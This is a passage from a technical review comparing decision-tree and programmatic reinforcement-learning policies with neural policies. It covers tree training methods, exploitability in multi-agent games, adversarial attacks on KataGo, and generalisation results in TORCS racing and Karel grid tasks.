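*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2025) introduces SYMPOL, a method that keeps a hard tree throughout training. Each node stores a score and a threshold for every feature. When the tree plays, each node compares only its top-scoring feature with the threshold and rounds the result to yes or no. The gradient calculation ignores this rounding, so the gradients are approximate, but the tree used after training is the same one that was trained.

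Hard trees are unstable in training because changing one split can change which states reach all the nodes below it. Marton and colleagues compensate by collecting more experience between updates as training goes on, up to 128 times the initial amount. During training, SYMPOL and DTPO also use a neural network to estimate how good each state is, but the finished policy does not use it.

The 2026 paper by Kohler, Akrour and Preux suggests a more fundamental reason why direct training remains difficult. It examines a 2021 scheme by Topin and colleagues in which a policy builds a tree as it plays. At each step, the policy either runs a test on the state, such as "is x at most 1?", for a small penalty, or takes an action in the game. It receives only the test results, never the full state, and those results are erased after each game action. The tests become the tree's internal nodes and the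 game actions become its leaves.

In a two-by-two grid with the start at the top left and the goal at the bottom right, a good policy can be a tree with one test. Before each move, it tests whether the agent is in the left column. If so, the agent moves right; otherwise, it moves down. But during learning, the agent must choose actions without knowing exactly where it is, and the same action can be right in one hidden position and wrong in another. Problems with this kind of hidden information are known to be hard.

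Kohler and colleagues tested standard algorithms, and others designed for hidden information, on simple tasks whose best trees they already knew. The algorithms consistently failed to find those trees, although they did find the best trees for tasks with no hidden information. DTPO and SYMPOL don't build trees by asking questions, so these failures don't directly apply to them, but they face some of the same difficulty because any small tree must treat many different states as the same.

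### How trees compare with neural policies

Vos and Verwer ran the broadest of these comparisons, with 17 tasks. They limited the trees to 16 leaves and trained each method three times. The two neural policies were a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns action values and also served as VIPER's teacher, and a policy trained with PPO, the algorithm from the curling project. Higher scores are better.

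| Task | VIPER tree | DTPO tree | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 367 | 494 | 306 | 493 |
| Cart-pole with swing-up | 444 | 414 | 599 | 517 |
| Pendulum | −207 | −628 | −154 | −149 |
| Frozen lake, 12 by 12 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| 3D navigation | 0 | 49.3 | 0 | 53.2 |
| Noughts and crosses against a random player | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Tiger chasing an antelope | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 1.00 |

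The better tree for each task had a higher average score than the better neural policy in four of the 17 tasks, tied in two and scored lower in eleven. Its four leads were tiny, and many of its deficits were also small, such as 5% in an inventory-management task. But in swing-up, where the pole starts out hanging down, the better tree earned about a quarter less reward.

The training method often mattered more than whether the policy was a tree. In 3D navigation, VIPER scored nothing because its teacher did too, while DTPO came close to PPO. In the frozen lake, a maze with slippery floors, Q-learning worked and PPO failed, and VIPER did far better than DTPO. Comparing only the VIPER tree with PPO could therefore give the false impression that trees in general do badly at navigation and well in the frozen lake.

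SYMPOL gave more consistent results in 2025. Marton and colleagues trained each method five times and tested each resulting policy in five games. The copied trees in this table have a maximum depth of eight, and the hardened trees were made from soft trees using the method from the 2020 work.

| Task | SYMPOL tree | Copied tree | Hardened tree | Neural policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 476 | 128 | 500 |
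| Acrobot | −80 | −75 | −205 | −72 |
| Lunar lander | −57 | −150 | −221 | 241 |
| Mountain car | 94 | 96 | −10 | 95 |
| Pendulum | −323 | −854 | −1,343 | −191 |

SYMPOL's trees had about 50 nodes on average after pruning, and the copied trees about 292. Marton and colleagues say SYMPOL has "no information loss", meaning that the trained tree is used unchanged. It can still perform much worse than a neural network, as it did on lunar lander. It did better on MiniGrid, a set of small grid puzzles with objects such as doors, keys and lava. On one lava puzzle it scored 0.953 and the neural policy 0.760, and on the other four puzzles the two scored nearly the same.

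INTERPRETER's trees did well on Atari games in 2024, partly because they can test the difference between two features. Trees with as few as 16 nodes beat their neural teachers at Pong, Asterix and Space Invaders. With 64 nodes, they matched or beat the teachers in six of the eight games. No tree of up to 64 nodes matched the teacher at Tennis. INTERPRETER also matched its teachers on two simulated robots, half-cheetah and swimmer, but it failed to control two others, Walker2d and Hopper.

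A likely reason is that Walker2d and Hopper have to stay upright, and in the standard versions a fall ends the episode. Half-cheetah and swimmer can make a clumsy movement and carry on. A tree that is slightly wrong at many steps may only slow them a little, but it may make Walker2d or Hopper fall and lose the reward from the rest of the episode.

### Which tasks need large trees?

Ordinary tests, which each check one feature, are poorly suited to decisions that depend on how two features relate. For example, if the right action depends on whether the ball is above the paddle, and both heights run from 0 to 100, then the boundary between UP and DOWN is a diagonal line on a chart of the two heights. Ordinary tests can only draw horizontal and vertical lines, so the tree has to approximate the diagonal with a staircase. A staircase of ten steps takes 19 tests and gets 2.5% of the chart wrong,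 while one of twenty steps takes 39 tests and gets 1.25% wrong. A single test on the difference between the heights matches the boundary exactly.

Tests that compare two features probably explain much of the gap between VIPER's 769 nodes for Pong and INTERPRETER's 16, although the two used different versions of the game. On Atari games, Kohler and colleagues found that no tree with only single-feature tests came close to the teacher's performance, even with many nodes. But the number of possible pairs grows quickly with the number of features. Some games have up to 200 features, and the program ran out of memory until the researchers removed the ones that never change.

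Fine control also needs many leaves, because an ordinary leaf holds one fixed output, while a robot's joints need forces that vary smoothly with its position and speed. The tree has to divide the range of situations into small pieces and store a separate output for each. VIPER's tree for half-cheetah had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, about 96% of its teacher's 4,189. Leaves that hold a formula instead of a fixed number can shrink such trees, but the reader then has to work through the formulas.

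Tasks with several phases also need more leaves. Vos and Verwer found that four leaves were enough for near-optimal play in ordinary cart-pole, where the policy only has to push the cart towards the side where the pole is leaning or falling. Swing-up needed between 64 and 128 leaves. The policy must first pump energy into the pole, then catch it at the top and balance it, while keeping the cart near the centre. The tree needs separate rules for each phase, as well as tests to decide which phase applies.

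Finally, a small tree can consider only a few features at once. A tree of depth six checks at most six before it acts. In the predator-prey game that Milani and colleagues used, each agent has 22 or 24 features describing the other agents and the obstacles, and they note that a small tree has trouble capturing the right behavior. Noughts and crosses has 27 features in Vos and Verwer's version, and their 16-leaf trees did clearly worse than the neural policies, even though the opponent moved at random.

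## Are trees steadier than neural policies against unfamiliar opponents?

Testing the claim about stability requires playing trees and neural policies against the same opponents. The appendix to the MAVIPER paper reports such a test, though in games simpler than curling. Milani and colleagues played their tree policies, and the neural policies the trees were trained to imitate, against the same five opponents.

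### Trees and their neural teachers

One of the games was physical deception, the target-guarding game from the previous section. The defenders succeed if they cover both targets at the same time at least once in 25 steps. The adversary succeeds if it reaches the real target at least once.

Two of the five adversaries were trees from MAVIPER and IVIPER, the team methods described earlier. A third tree learned to copy the neural teacher's moves from recorded games. A fourth came from fitted Q-iteration, which estimates the value of each action instead of copying a teacher. The fifth was the neural teacher itself, trained with MADDPG, a reinforcement learning algorithm for several agents. The tree defenders in this table come from MAVIPER, the best of the tree methods. All the trees had a maximum depth of four.

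| Adversary | Tree defenders succeed | Neural defenders succeed | Adversary succeeds against trees | Adversary succeeds against neural defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAVIPER tree | 76% | 93% | 42% | 40% |
| IVIPER tree | 78% | 92% | 39% | 43% |
| Copied tree | 79% | 92% | 40% | 46% |
| Fitted Q-iteration tree | 77% | 79% | 7% | 8% |
| Neural | 76% | 90% | 71% | 62% |
| Average | 77% | 89% | 40% | 40% |
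| Highest minus lowest | 3 points | 14 points | 64 points | 54 points |

The success rate of MAVIPER's tree defenders varied by only 3 points across adversaries, while the neural defenders' varied by 14. But the neural defenders did better against every adversary, and their worst result equalled the trees' best. The invented policies A and B in the first section showed the same pattern, with the steadier policy being the one nobody would choose. IVIPER's defenders were even steadier than MAVIPER's, at 32% to 34%, and those from fitted Q-iteration varied by only one point because they almost never succeeded.

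The last two columns show how often the adversary reached the real target. This is a separate measure of the defenders because both sides can succeed in the same episode. By this measure, the trees and the neural defenders did equally well on average, but the trees' results varied more and their worst case was worse. Covering both targets depends mostly on how the defenders move, which may be why the trees' success rate barely changed from one adversary to the next.

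The tree policies' results also varied less when the policies being compared were the adversaries. MAVIPER's adversary succeeded in 37% to 45% of episodes, depending on the defenders, and the neural adversary in 58% to 77%. No tree adversary did better than 50%, the rate at which an adversary choosing between the two targets at random would pick the real one. Milani and colleagues suggest that these trees may be too simple to capture important details about the defenders. Their steadiness may therefore reflect a weakness, since a policy that hardly reacts to its opponent will tend to get similar results against all of them.

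The second game was predator-prey, in which two predators chase two faster prey. The score is the average number of times the predators touch the prey per episode, so a higher score is better for the predators and worse for the prey.

| | Tree predators | Neural predators | Tree prey | Neural prey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average touches | 2.51 | 3.90 | 1.76 | 1.11 |
| Highest minus lowest | 2.12 | 3.28 | 2.32 | 2.40 |
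| Worst case | 1.37 | 2.54 | 2.78 | 2.54 |

The neural policies again had a better average and worst case in both roles. The neural predators' worst result was slightly above the tree predators' average. The trees' results varied less, though the difference was negligible for prey. In one pairing, the trees did better than their neural teachers. MAVIPER's predators touched IVIPER's prey 3.49 times per episode, compared with 3.36 for the neural predators.

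This is only modest evidence about trees in general. The worlds are tiny, and deeper trees might have done better. Milani and colleagues trained only one set of neural teachers, and another training run could have produced different neural results. The trees also learned from the policies they competed with, which makes it hard for them to outperform those policies.

The opponents weren't very unfamiliar either. Three of the five had learned from the neural teacher, a fourth was the teacher itself, and only fitted Q-iteration had learned in a different way. The neural defenders' success rate fell to 79% against the fitted Q-iteration adversary, compared with at least 90% against the others, even though it was by far the weakest of the five. Perhaps the neural defenders relied on the adversary behaving sensibly. But the neural predators still did well against fitted Q-iteration's prey, touching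 it 4.98 times per episode, so this is weak evidence at most.

### When the opponent just behaves differently

Pong gives a clearer example of a policy failing because its opponent behaves oddly. Many policies fail when the opponent stands still after returning the ball (see the first section).

The policy fails because it has learned a shortcut, following the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. Reinforcement learning doesn't favor the ball, because following either one earns the same reward in the original game. But if the opponent returns the ball and stops at height 50 while the ball travels to height 80, a policy that follows the paddle waits at 50 and misses, whereas one that follows the ball moves to 80.

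A decision tree can make the same mistake. A tree whose main test is "is the opponent's paddle higher than mine?" would play the original game well and fail in the same way. A tree that copies a neural teacher with this shortcut may well inherit it, since the original games contain almost no examples where the shortcut and the correct rule lead to different moves. A person writing the tree would probably test the ball's height instead, but only because they already know that the ball is what matters.

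Training against a more varied opponent would also remove the shortcut. If the opponent sometimes stood still during training, the policy would lose points by following the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

### How a weak player beat a superhuman Go program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for weaknesses to exploit, which the Pong opponent wasn't trying to do. Their target was KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned by self-play and plays far better than any human. KataGo isn't a pure neural policy because it combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, but the researchers attacked it both with and without the search.

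The attacker, also a neural network with search, trained by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, because its purpose was to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to the weights. An untrained attacker would lose every game to a superhuman opponent and learn little, so training started against an early version of KataGo and moved on to stronger versions as the attacker improved.

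The first attacker exploited the end of the game. A game of Go ends when both players pass. KataGo passed when it seemed to control most of the board, but under the scoring rules it had trained on, it got no points for areas where the attacker still had stones. The attacker then passed too and won. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's.

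Wang and colleagues fixed this weakness with a hand-written rule that forbids KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The rule left KataGo about as strong as before. They then repeated the attack on the patched program and found a different weakness.

In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it. The second attacker got KataGo to build a ring-shaped group and then surrounded the ring. KataGo didn't respond to the threat until it was too late. The attacker won all 1,048 games in which KataGo played without search. The amount of search is measured in visits per move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but the attacker still won 95.7% of games. At ten million visits, the attacker won 72%. The attack took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

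The attackers are very weak Go players. They beat KataGo, which beats professionals, but human amateurs can beat them, much as in rock-paper-scissors. The ring attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out themselves.

KataGo's worst-case performance against conventional Go players would look excellent, because none of them would have thought to play in the way that exposes its weakness.

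### Can training remove the weakness?

Beginners can learn to defend against the ring attack from a short explanation, so it seems a superhuman program should be able to learn too. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* and trained new attackers against each.

KataGo's developer had already introduced the first defence. From December 2022, KataGo practised handling ring-shaped groups by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions that contained them. The second defence was nine rounds of alternating training. In each round, KataGo trained until it could beat the latest attacker, which then trained against the improved KataGo. For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a new program that used a transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. A convolutional network builds up its representation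 of the board from small patches, so it might have trouble with a ring that spans much of the board. In a transformer, distant points can influence each other directly.

| Defended program | Visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo with ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo with ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
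| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these programs played at or near the level of the best humans, or far above it. The defences did help. *Beyond the Board*, an online account of the project, reports that the attacker that won 65% of games against the December 2023 network won 27% when KataGo had 65,536 visits. Another new attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round version at 512 visits, but 4% at 4,096.

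The defended programs had little trouble with attacks they had already seen. In the nine-round experiment, KataGo quickly learned to beat each attacker in more than 95% of games when it had enough search, and it continued to beat the earlier ones. The next attacker would then find a ring that differed slightly in size, position or the shape of the stones inside it. These differences hardly matter to a human, but what KataGo learned from one ring often didn't carry over to the next. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated attack in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits.

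Over the nine rounds, the attackers needed 18 times as much computing as the defender. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, if someone can find a way to generate them with much less computing.

The transformer result suggests that the convolutional network wasn't the cause. Self-play is a more likely cause. Ring-shaped groups seldom arise when two copies of the same program play each other, so the program trains on few examples of them. If it misjudges them, its opponent misjudges them in the same way and never exploits the mistake.

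In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues built a network that alternates between convolutional and transformer layers. In games started from 24 positions that already contained a ring, the original ring attacker won 70% against a purely convolutional network and 24% against the mixed one. However, the team didn't train a new attacker against the mixed network. KataGo's practice positions had also protected KataGo from the original attacker, but that protection didn't last once the attacker could adapt.

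KataGo has since switched to transformers. Its training site announced the first official release to support them in July 2026 and began using them for self-play soon after 25 August. According to the site, they are stronger and more efficient than all earlier KataGo models. The site's ratings come from games between KataGo networks, which could all share the same weakness, and it gives no results against trained attackers, so it is unclear whether the new networks still have it.

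### How much depends on the training opponents?

Lin and colleagues treat poor play against unfamiliar opponents as a property of reinforcement learning. But each neural policy in the curling loop trained against a single tree, which is about the narrowest training possible. Training against other opponents can give quite different results.

*Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* compares three choices of training opponent in a four-player card game where the first player to get rid of all their cards wins. The neural policy trains with PPO against its current self, saved earlier versions of itself, or a fixed rule-based player called Smart. Each trained policy then played 1,000 games against three copies of each test opponent: Random, which picks any legal move; Greedy, which plays the weakest cards it legally can; and Smart, which weighs several strategic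 considerations. A player no better than its opponents would win 25% of the time.

| Training opponent | Wins against Random | Wins against Greedy | Wins against Smart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current self | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| Earlier selves | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| Smart only | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |

Training against only one fixed opponent, Smart, gave the worst results in every column. The policy did worse against Random and Greedy, which it had never met, and even against Smart. The paper attributes this to Smart always playing the same way in the same situation, so the policy saw only a narrow range of positions. The self-play policy faced weak opponents at first and stronger ones as it improved.

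Part of the gap may simply come from the amount of training data. In self-play, the policy controls all four players and learns from all their decisions. Against Smart, it controls one player, so it gets roughly a quarter as many decisions from the same number of games. The paper also reports only one training run for each setting. With 1,000 test games, luck in the cards alone could explain the 3-point difference between current and earlier selves, though probably not the 6-point difference between self-play and Smart-only training.

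Even so, the self-play policy did well against all three of these rule-based opponents without having trained against any of them. This is evidence against the idea that neural policies generally do poorly against unfamiliar opponents.

Some randomness also helped. The policies in the table were trained with a small bonus for spreading out their action probabilities. Without the bonus, the policy often put more than 90% probability on a single move, and its win rate against Smart was 37.1% instead of 43.5%. Doubling the bonus reduced the win rate to 39.7%. In a game with hidden cards, predictable play gives away information, but too much randomness leads to bad moves.

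Another approach is to train several specialist policies and choose between them during play. Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games*, did this in a simulated chase. They began with a simple evader and trained pursuers to catch it, then trained a better evader against those pursuers, and so on. This produced a set of pursuer policies, each a best response to one kind of evader. But a policy tuned to one evader may do badly against another, and the pursuers aren't given the evader's type.

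Guessing the evader's most likely type and using the matching policy doesn't always give the pursuers the best average score. Suppose the evader has a 60% chance of being type A and a 40% chance of being type B. The specialist against A scores 10 against A and 0 against B, for an average of 6. The specialist against B scores 7 against A and 9 against B, for an average of 7.8. The pursuers should use the specialist against B, although A is more likely.

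Kalanther and colleagues compared selectors that guess the evader's type with one that learned from reward which specialist to use at each step. The reward-trained selector did better, and it often chose a specialist other than the one matched to the actual evader. All the evaders came from the set used in training, so the pursuers had to identify a known kind of opponent, which is an easier test than facing a completely new kind.

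An opponent may also be dangerous only in some environments, such as on certain maps. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a training method, MAESTRO, that picks the opponent and the environment together for this reason.

These experiments mostly measure results against a limited set of opponents. MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* (2026) describes a benchmark, presented that April, that measures exploitability itself. It covers five two-player games with hidden information, including the bluffing game Liar's Dice and versions of noughts and crosses in which players can't see each other's moves. The games have up to 30 billion states, counting every possible history separately. Earlier researchers had typically calculated exploitability only for games about 100,000 times smaller.

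In all five games, neural networks trained with policy gradients, the general-purpose family that includes PPO, were less exploitable than networks trained with algorithms built on game theory, which many researchers had assumed would be the least exploitable. The policy-gradient networks also won when the two kinds played each other. So the broad family of methods that left the curling testers so specialised can also produce relatively robust players when the training is right. The benchmark compared neural networks only with other neural networks, so we can't tell from it how a tree would score.

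### Is a fixed tree any harder to exploit?

KataGo shows that a very strong neural player can still lose to an opponent trained against it. This would favor trees only if trees lost less often to opponents trained against them.

In the physical deception game, Milani and colleagues froze one side's trees and trained a new neural policy against them until it stopped improving. MAVIPER's defenders were the least exploitable tree defenders at all three depths tested. Among adversaries, which have no teammates to coordinate with, the simple copied trees did best.

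Milani and colleagues didn't repeat the test with frozen neural defenders, so the test shows which trees are harder to exploit but not how trees compare with networks. The earlier table offers a small clue about that comparison. The neural adversary had learned to play against neural defenders, yet it reached the real target 71% of the time against the trees and 62% against the neural defenders. An adversary trained specifically against the trees should do at least as well against them, if its training succeeds.

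A small tree might be hard to fool because it uses only a few features, and an opponent can't mislead it through features it ignores. The paddle tree from the first section tests the ball and its own paddle but never the opponent's paddle, so an opponent can't confuse it by standing still.

But the opponent also controls where the ball goes. Suppose the ball takes 20 steps to cross the screen, and the paddle starts at height 50 and moves 3 units per step. The opponent hits the ball from height 50 so that it rises 5 units per step, bounces off the top wall at 100 after 10 steps and comes back down to 50. The tree moves the paddle up after the ball and reverses too late, so the paddle is at 68 when the ball arrives at 50. The paddle misses unless it is more than 36 units tall, but it would have returned the ball if it had stayed still.

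A learning opponent only has to find this shot once, because the tree always reacts the same way and the shot will win again whenever the opponent can set up the same position. A deterministic neural policy is just as repeatable, and KataGo without search lost all 1,048 of its games against the ring attacker. An opponent can keep practising against either kind for as long as the policy stays frozen.

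The curling trees fared much like KataGo. Each revision made the tree slower to beat, but the neural testers kept finding ways to win. The rock-paper-scissors programs that Lanctot and colleagues collected were mostly hand-written, and they also lost heavily to opponents trained against them. These experiments show that opponents can learn to beat policies with readable rules. None of them put a tree and a neural policy of similar strength through the same attack, so they can't show which would take more effort to beat.

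A fair comparison now looks feasible. The 2026 benchmark could in principle score both trees and networks, since exploitability depends only on what a policy does in each situation. For games too large for an exact calculation, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* presents MADRID, which searches for varied situations where a policy of any type plays badly, without training an opponent. Milani and colleagues' test would need only one more set of challengers, trained against the neural defenders.

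## Does the advantage come from the tree or from the knowledge built into it?

The invented paddle tree ignores the opponent's paddle because its designer left that feature out, and a neural policy given the same three features would ignore it too. In comparisons between rule-based and neural players, the two sides often have different knowledge built in, and the tree then gets credit for its designer's choices.

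Prior knowledge can enter a player in at least six places:

| Where knowledge enters | Example | How a neural policy could get it too |
|---|---|---|
| Features | The gap between ball and paddle | Take the gap as an input |
| Thresholds | How far a car can drift before it should slow down | Take the result of the test as an input |
| Available actions | A few sensible bet sizes in poker | Choose from the same short list |
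| Building blocks of the language | A routine for hitting a stone in curling | Choose which routine to run |
| Starting program | A slow but safe driving program | Learn corrections to that program |
| Reward | Points for staying near the centre of a track | Train on the same reward |

A comparison is fair only if both policies receive the same knowledge. Suppose a tree with hand-built features wins 70% of its games, and a network that sees only the screen wins 40%. If the network wins 65% once it has the tree's features, then the features account for 25 points of the 30-point gap, and at most 5 are due to the tree itself. Lin and colleagues partly equalized the knowledge in curling by giving both kinds of player the stones' coordinates.

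### Racing with a safe starting program

The evidence for programs looks strong in TORCS, a car-racing simulator in which a policy reads 29 sensors and sets the acceleration, steering and brakes. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Le and colleagues, 2019) introduced PROPEL, a method that learns programs and trees for this task.

PROPEL starts from a program and repeats two steps. First, it trains a neural network to improve the driving by adding a small correction to each of the program's actions. Then it searches for a new program that imitates the corrected driving. The final policy is a program and does not include the network.

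The programs can use PID controllers, a standard engineering tool. A PID controller compares a sensor reading with a target and adds up three terms: one for the current error, one for the accumulated past errors and one for how fast the reading is changing. One program that PROPEL found for the accelerator amounts to this:

```
if the car is within 0.011 of the centre line:
    PID controller with target engine speed 0.45
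else:
    PID controller with target engine speed 0.39
```

The weights on the three terms are 3.54, 0.03 and 53.39. Suppose the engine speed has stayed at 0.40 for five readings and the controller adds up the last five errors. Near the centre line, each error is 0.05, so the output is 3.54 × 0.05 + 0.03 × 0.25, or about 0.18, and the car accelerates. Further out, each error is −0.01, the output is about −0.04, and the car eases off. PROPEL learned the numbers, but people supplied the idea of holding an engine speed steady with a PID controller.

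Verma and colleagues also supplied the starting program, a simple hand-written PID controller. They trained each method 25 times per track, using DDPG, a reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions, for the neural policy. Each table cell gives the median lap time and the share of runs that produced a policy that crashed.

| Track | Starting program | Neural policy | PROPEL program | PROPEL tree |
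|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track | 313 s, 0% | 79 s, 24% | 94 s, 4% | 78 s, 4% |
| E-Road | 323 s, 0% | 90 s, 28% | 119 s, 4% | 79 s, 4% |
| Aalborg | 244 s, 0% | 101 s, 40% | 147 s, 12% | 110 s, 16% |
| Ruudskogen | 340 s, 0% | no median, 68% | 125 s, 16% | 119 s, 24% |
| Alpine-2 | 403 s, 0% | no median, 92% | 257 s, 16% | 236 s, 36% |

Verma and colleagues then tested each policy on the four tracks it hadn't trained on, which gives 20 combinations of training track and test track. In ten of them, at least half of the programs finished a lap. The same was true of the trees in five combinations and the neural policies in two. The neural policies had almost no chance in eight of the 20, because most of those trained on Ruudskogen or Alpine-2 couldn't finish a lap even on their training track. The gap is much smaller in the other 12 combinations, where the programs succeeded in five, the trees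 in three and the neural policies in two.

The starting program was very slow but never crashed on any track, and a good deal of PROPEL's safety seems to come from it. Verma and colleagues also tested two older methods, including VIPER, that produce a program or tree by copying a finished neural policy. These copies had exactly the same crash rates as the neural policy on all five tracks, from 24% on G-Track to 92% on Alpine-2, so being a program or a tree didn't make them any safer.

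PROPEL's results also suggest that the built-in knowledge matters. When it started from a neural policy instead of the hand-written program, its crash rates went back up to 68% on Ruudskogen and 92% on Alpine-2. On the two easiest tracks, however, its programs still crashed in only 12% and 8% of runs, about half the neural rate or less, so the training loop also contributes to the advantage.

The starting program matters less where neural training is reliable. In mountain car, a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to get up a hill. The starting program scored 0.59 on this task, while PROPEL's trees scored 96.6, nearly as high as the neural policy's 97.2.

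### Giving the network a controller too

Verma and colleagues didn't give their neural competitor the starting program. *Control Regularization for Reduced Variance Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an experiment that did something similar, on a different TORCS track. The car's action was a weighted average of the network's choice and that of a simple hand-written controller:

action = (network's action + λ × controller's action) / (1 + λ).

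With λ at 4, the controller has 80% of the weight. The best version adjusted λ while driving, giving the controller more influence when the network's recent predictions of future reward had been poor. This version was faster than both the controller and an ordinary DDPG policy, and its results varied much less between training runs.

This shows that a hand-written controller can make neural training more reliable too. The paper reports no races on unseen tracks, so it doesn't show how well such a policy would generalise. The controller also keeps influencing the car after training, so the final policy is partly hand-written. In a cart-pole test, simply pre-training the network on the controller's behavior worked less well, and the results still varied a lot.

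### Cautious neural drivers

In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) re-examined four papers, including the PROPEL paper, that had found better generalisation from programs. They suspected that the neural drivers crashed on new tracks because they had learned to drive too fast. A policy that never has to slow down on its training track won't be ready for sharper turns elsewhere.

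They tested this by changing one number, β, in the reward:

reward = β × V cos θ − |V sin θ| − V|d|.

Here V is the car's speed, θ is the angle between the car and the track, and d is the distance from the centre line. When the car points straight along the track (θ = 0), the reward is V × (β − |d|). If d is 0.6, the original β of 1 gives a reward of 0.4V, which increases with speed. Lowering β to 0.5 changes the reward to −0.1V, so driving faster reduces it.

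The table compares results for the new neural policies with earlier results for programs from NDPS, PROPEL's predecessor, and for neural policies trained with the original reward. The percentages show how many of the cautious policies that had mastered the training track could also finish the new one.

| Track | Program | Neural, original reward | Neural, cautious reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 61 s | 54 s | 77 s |
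| G-Track-2 | 100 s | crashed | 108 s (76%) |
| E-Road | 111 s | crashed | 114 s (69%) |
| Aalborg (training) | 158 s | 109 s | 144 s |
| Alpine-2 | 196 s | crashed | 193 s (100%) |
| Ruudskogen | 199 s | crashed | 166 s (100%) |

This is good evidence that a neural policy can generalise in TORCS. The training method is less impressive, because only 13 of the 30 policies trained on G-Track-1 learned to complete a lap of that track, and only 4 of the 15 trained on Aalborg did the same on theirs, so the 100% figure is based on four policies.

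Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that the programs would also stop generalising if training made them as fast as the original neural policies. They didn't test this, but PROPEL's results are consistent with it. Its trees had faster median laps than its programs on all five training tracks but finished half as many of the new combinations. The trees also lacked the PID building blocks, so speed may not be the whole explanation.

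### Seeing less of the grid

The second re-examination used Karel, a simulated robot that moves around a grid and handles markers. An earlier method, LEAPS, had learned programs on 8-by-8 or 12-by-12 grids, and these programs sometimes worked on 100-by-100 grids, where neural policies had mostly failed.

But the programs could use only a few local tests, such as whether the square in front was clear, while one of the neural policies saw the whole grid. A policy with local tests can learn to follow the right-hand wall, a rule that works in mazes of any size. That rule is much harder to learn from a picture of the whole maze.

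Rajabpour and colleagues gave a small, plain neural network the local tests and the robot's last action. The last action matters because the squares around the robot can look the same whether it is going up or down a staircase. Another neural policy from the earlier work used local tests and an LSTM, a more complex network with memory, but often failed to learn even the small problems. The scores below are for the large grids, with those for the small training grids in brackets. The maximum is 1.

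| Task | LEAPS program | Network, whole grid | LSTM, local tests | Small network, local tests and last action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stair climber | 1.00 (1.00) | 0.00 (1.00) | 0.00 (0.13) | 1.00 (1.00) |
| Maze | 1.00 (1.00) | 0.00 (1.00) | 0.04 (1.00) | 1.00 (1.00) |
| Top off | 0.21 (0.81) | 0.01 (0.32) | 0.15 (0.63) | 1.00 (1.00) |
| Four corners | 0.45 (0.45) | 0.00 (0.29) | 0.37 (0.36) | 1.00 (1.00) |
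| Harvester | 0.00 (0.45) | 0.00 (0.90) | 0.02 (0.32) | 0.04 (0.59) |

The small network matched the programs on two tasks and clearly beat them on two more. Nothing generalised on the harvester task. The new networks benefited from a thorough search over 216 possible combinations of training settings, so some of their improvement over the older networks may come from tuning. Still, the perfect scores show that these tasks don't require a program.

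The gain came from removing information, and someone had to know what to keep. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, found a similar effect in Atari games. When they masked everything in the image except task-relevant objects, neural policies coped better with unfamiliar changes to the game and needed less training.

### A tight parking space

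The third case was less favourable to neural policies. A car had to get out of a space between two parked cars, with gaps of 12 to 13.5 units in training and 11 to 12 in the test. The programmatic policy was a state machine, which stays in one mode, such as "forward and left", until a simple condition is met and then switches to another.

The neural policies solved 86% of the training cases but only 18% of the test cases, while the state machines solved 26% and 16%. So the neural policies did slightly better on the test cases, although their performance fell much further from training to test.

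The state machines look better if the goal is a policy that always works. Two of the 30 solved all 100 test cases, and none of the 15 neural policies did. That difference could easily be luck. If neural policies were fully reliable at the same rate, one in 15, a sample of 15 would still contain none about 36% of the time. Rajabpour and colleagues conclude that both kinds of policy struggle here, but they found no neural policy that generalised reliably.

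### Which tasks would still favour programs?

Rajabpour and colleagues argue that researchers should look for tasks in which a policy needs a kind of memory that networks have trouble learning. Their example is a maze with wide corridors, where following a wall no longer works well. A program can find the shortest path with breadth-first search, which keeps a queue of squares to examine. It takes the first square, adds any unvisited neighbours to the end of the queue, and repeats until it reaches the goal. The queue can grow with the maze, while the network they tested had to store its memory in 64 numbers.

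The network scored 0.09 on 20-by-20 mazes and 0.11 on 100-by-100 mazes. A language model wrote a breadth-first search program that scored 1.00 on both.

The argument about memory is plausible, but this experiment is a poor test of it. The printed program reads the positions of the goal and all the walls, then plans the whole route before moving. The network appears to have received only the squares around the robot and its last action. Rajabpour and colleagues acknowledge that breadth-first search assumes the robot can "jump around" the maze. A fairer test would give the network the full map or make the program explore the maze by moving through it. The language model's training data presumably also included breadth-first search, which is another source of prior knowledge.

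### When trees and networks share the same features

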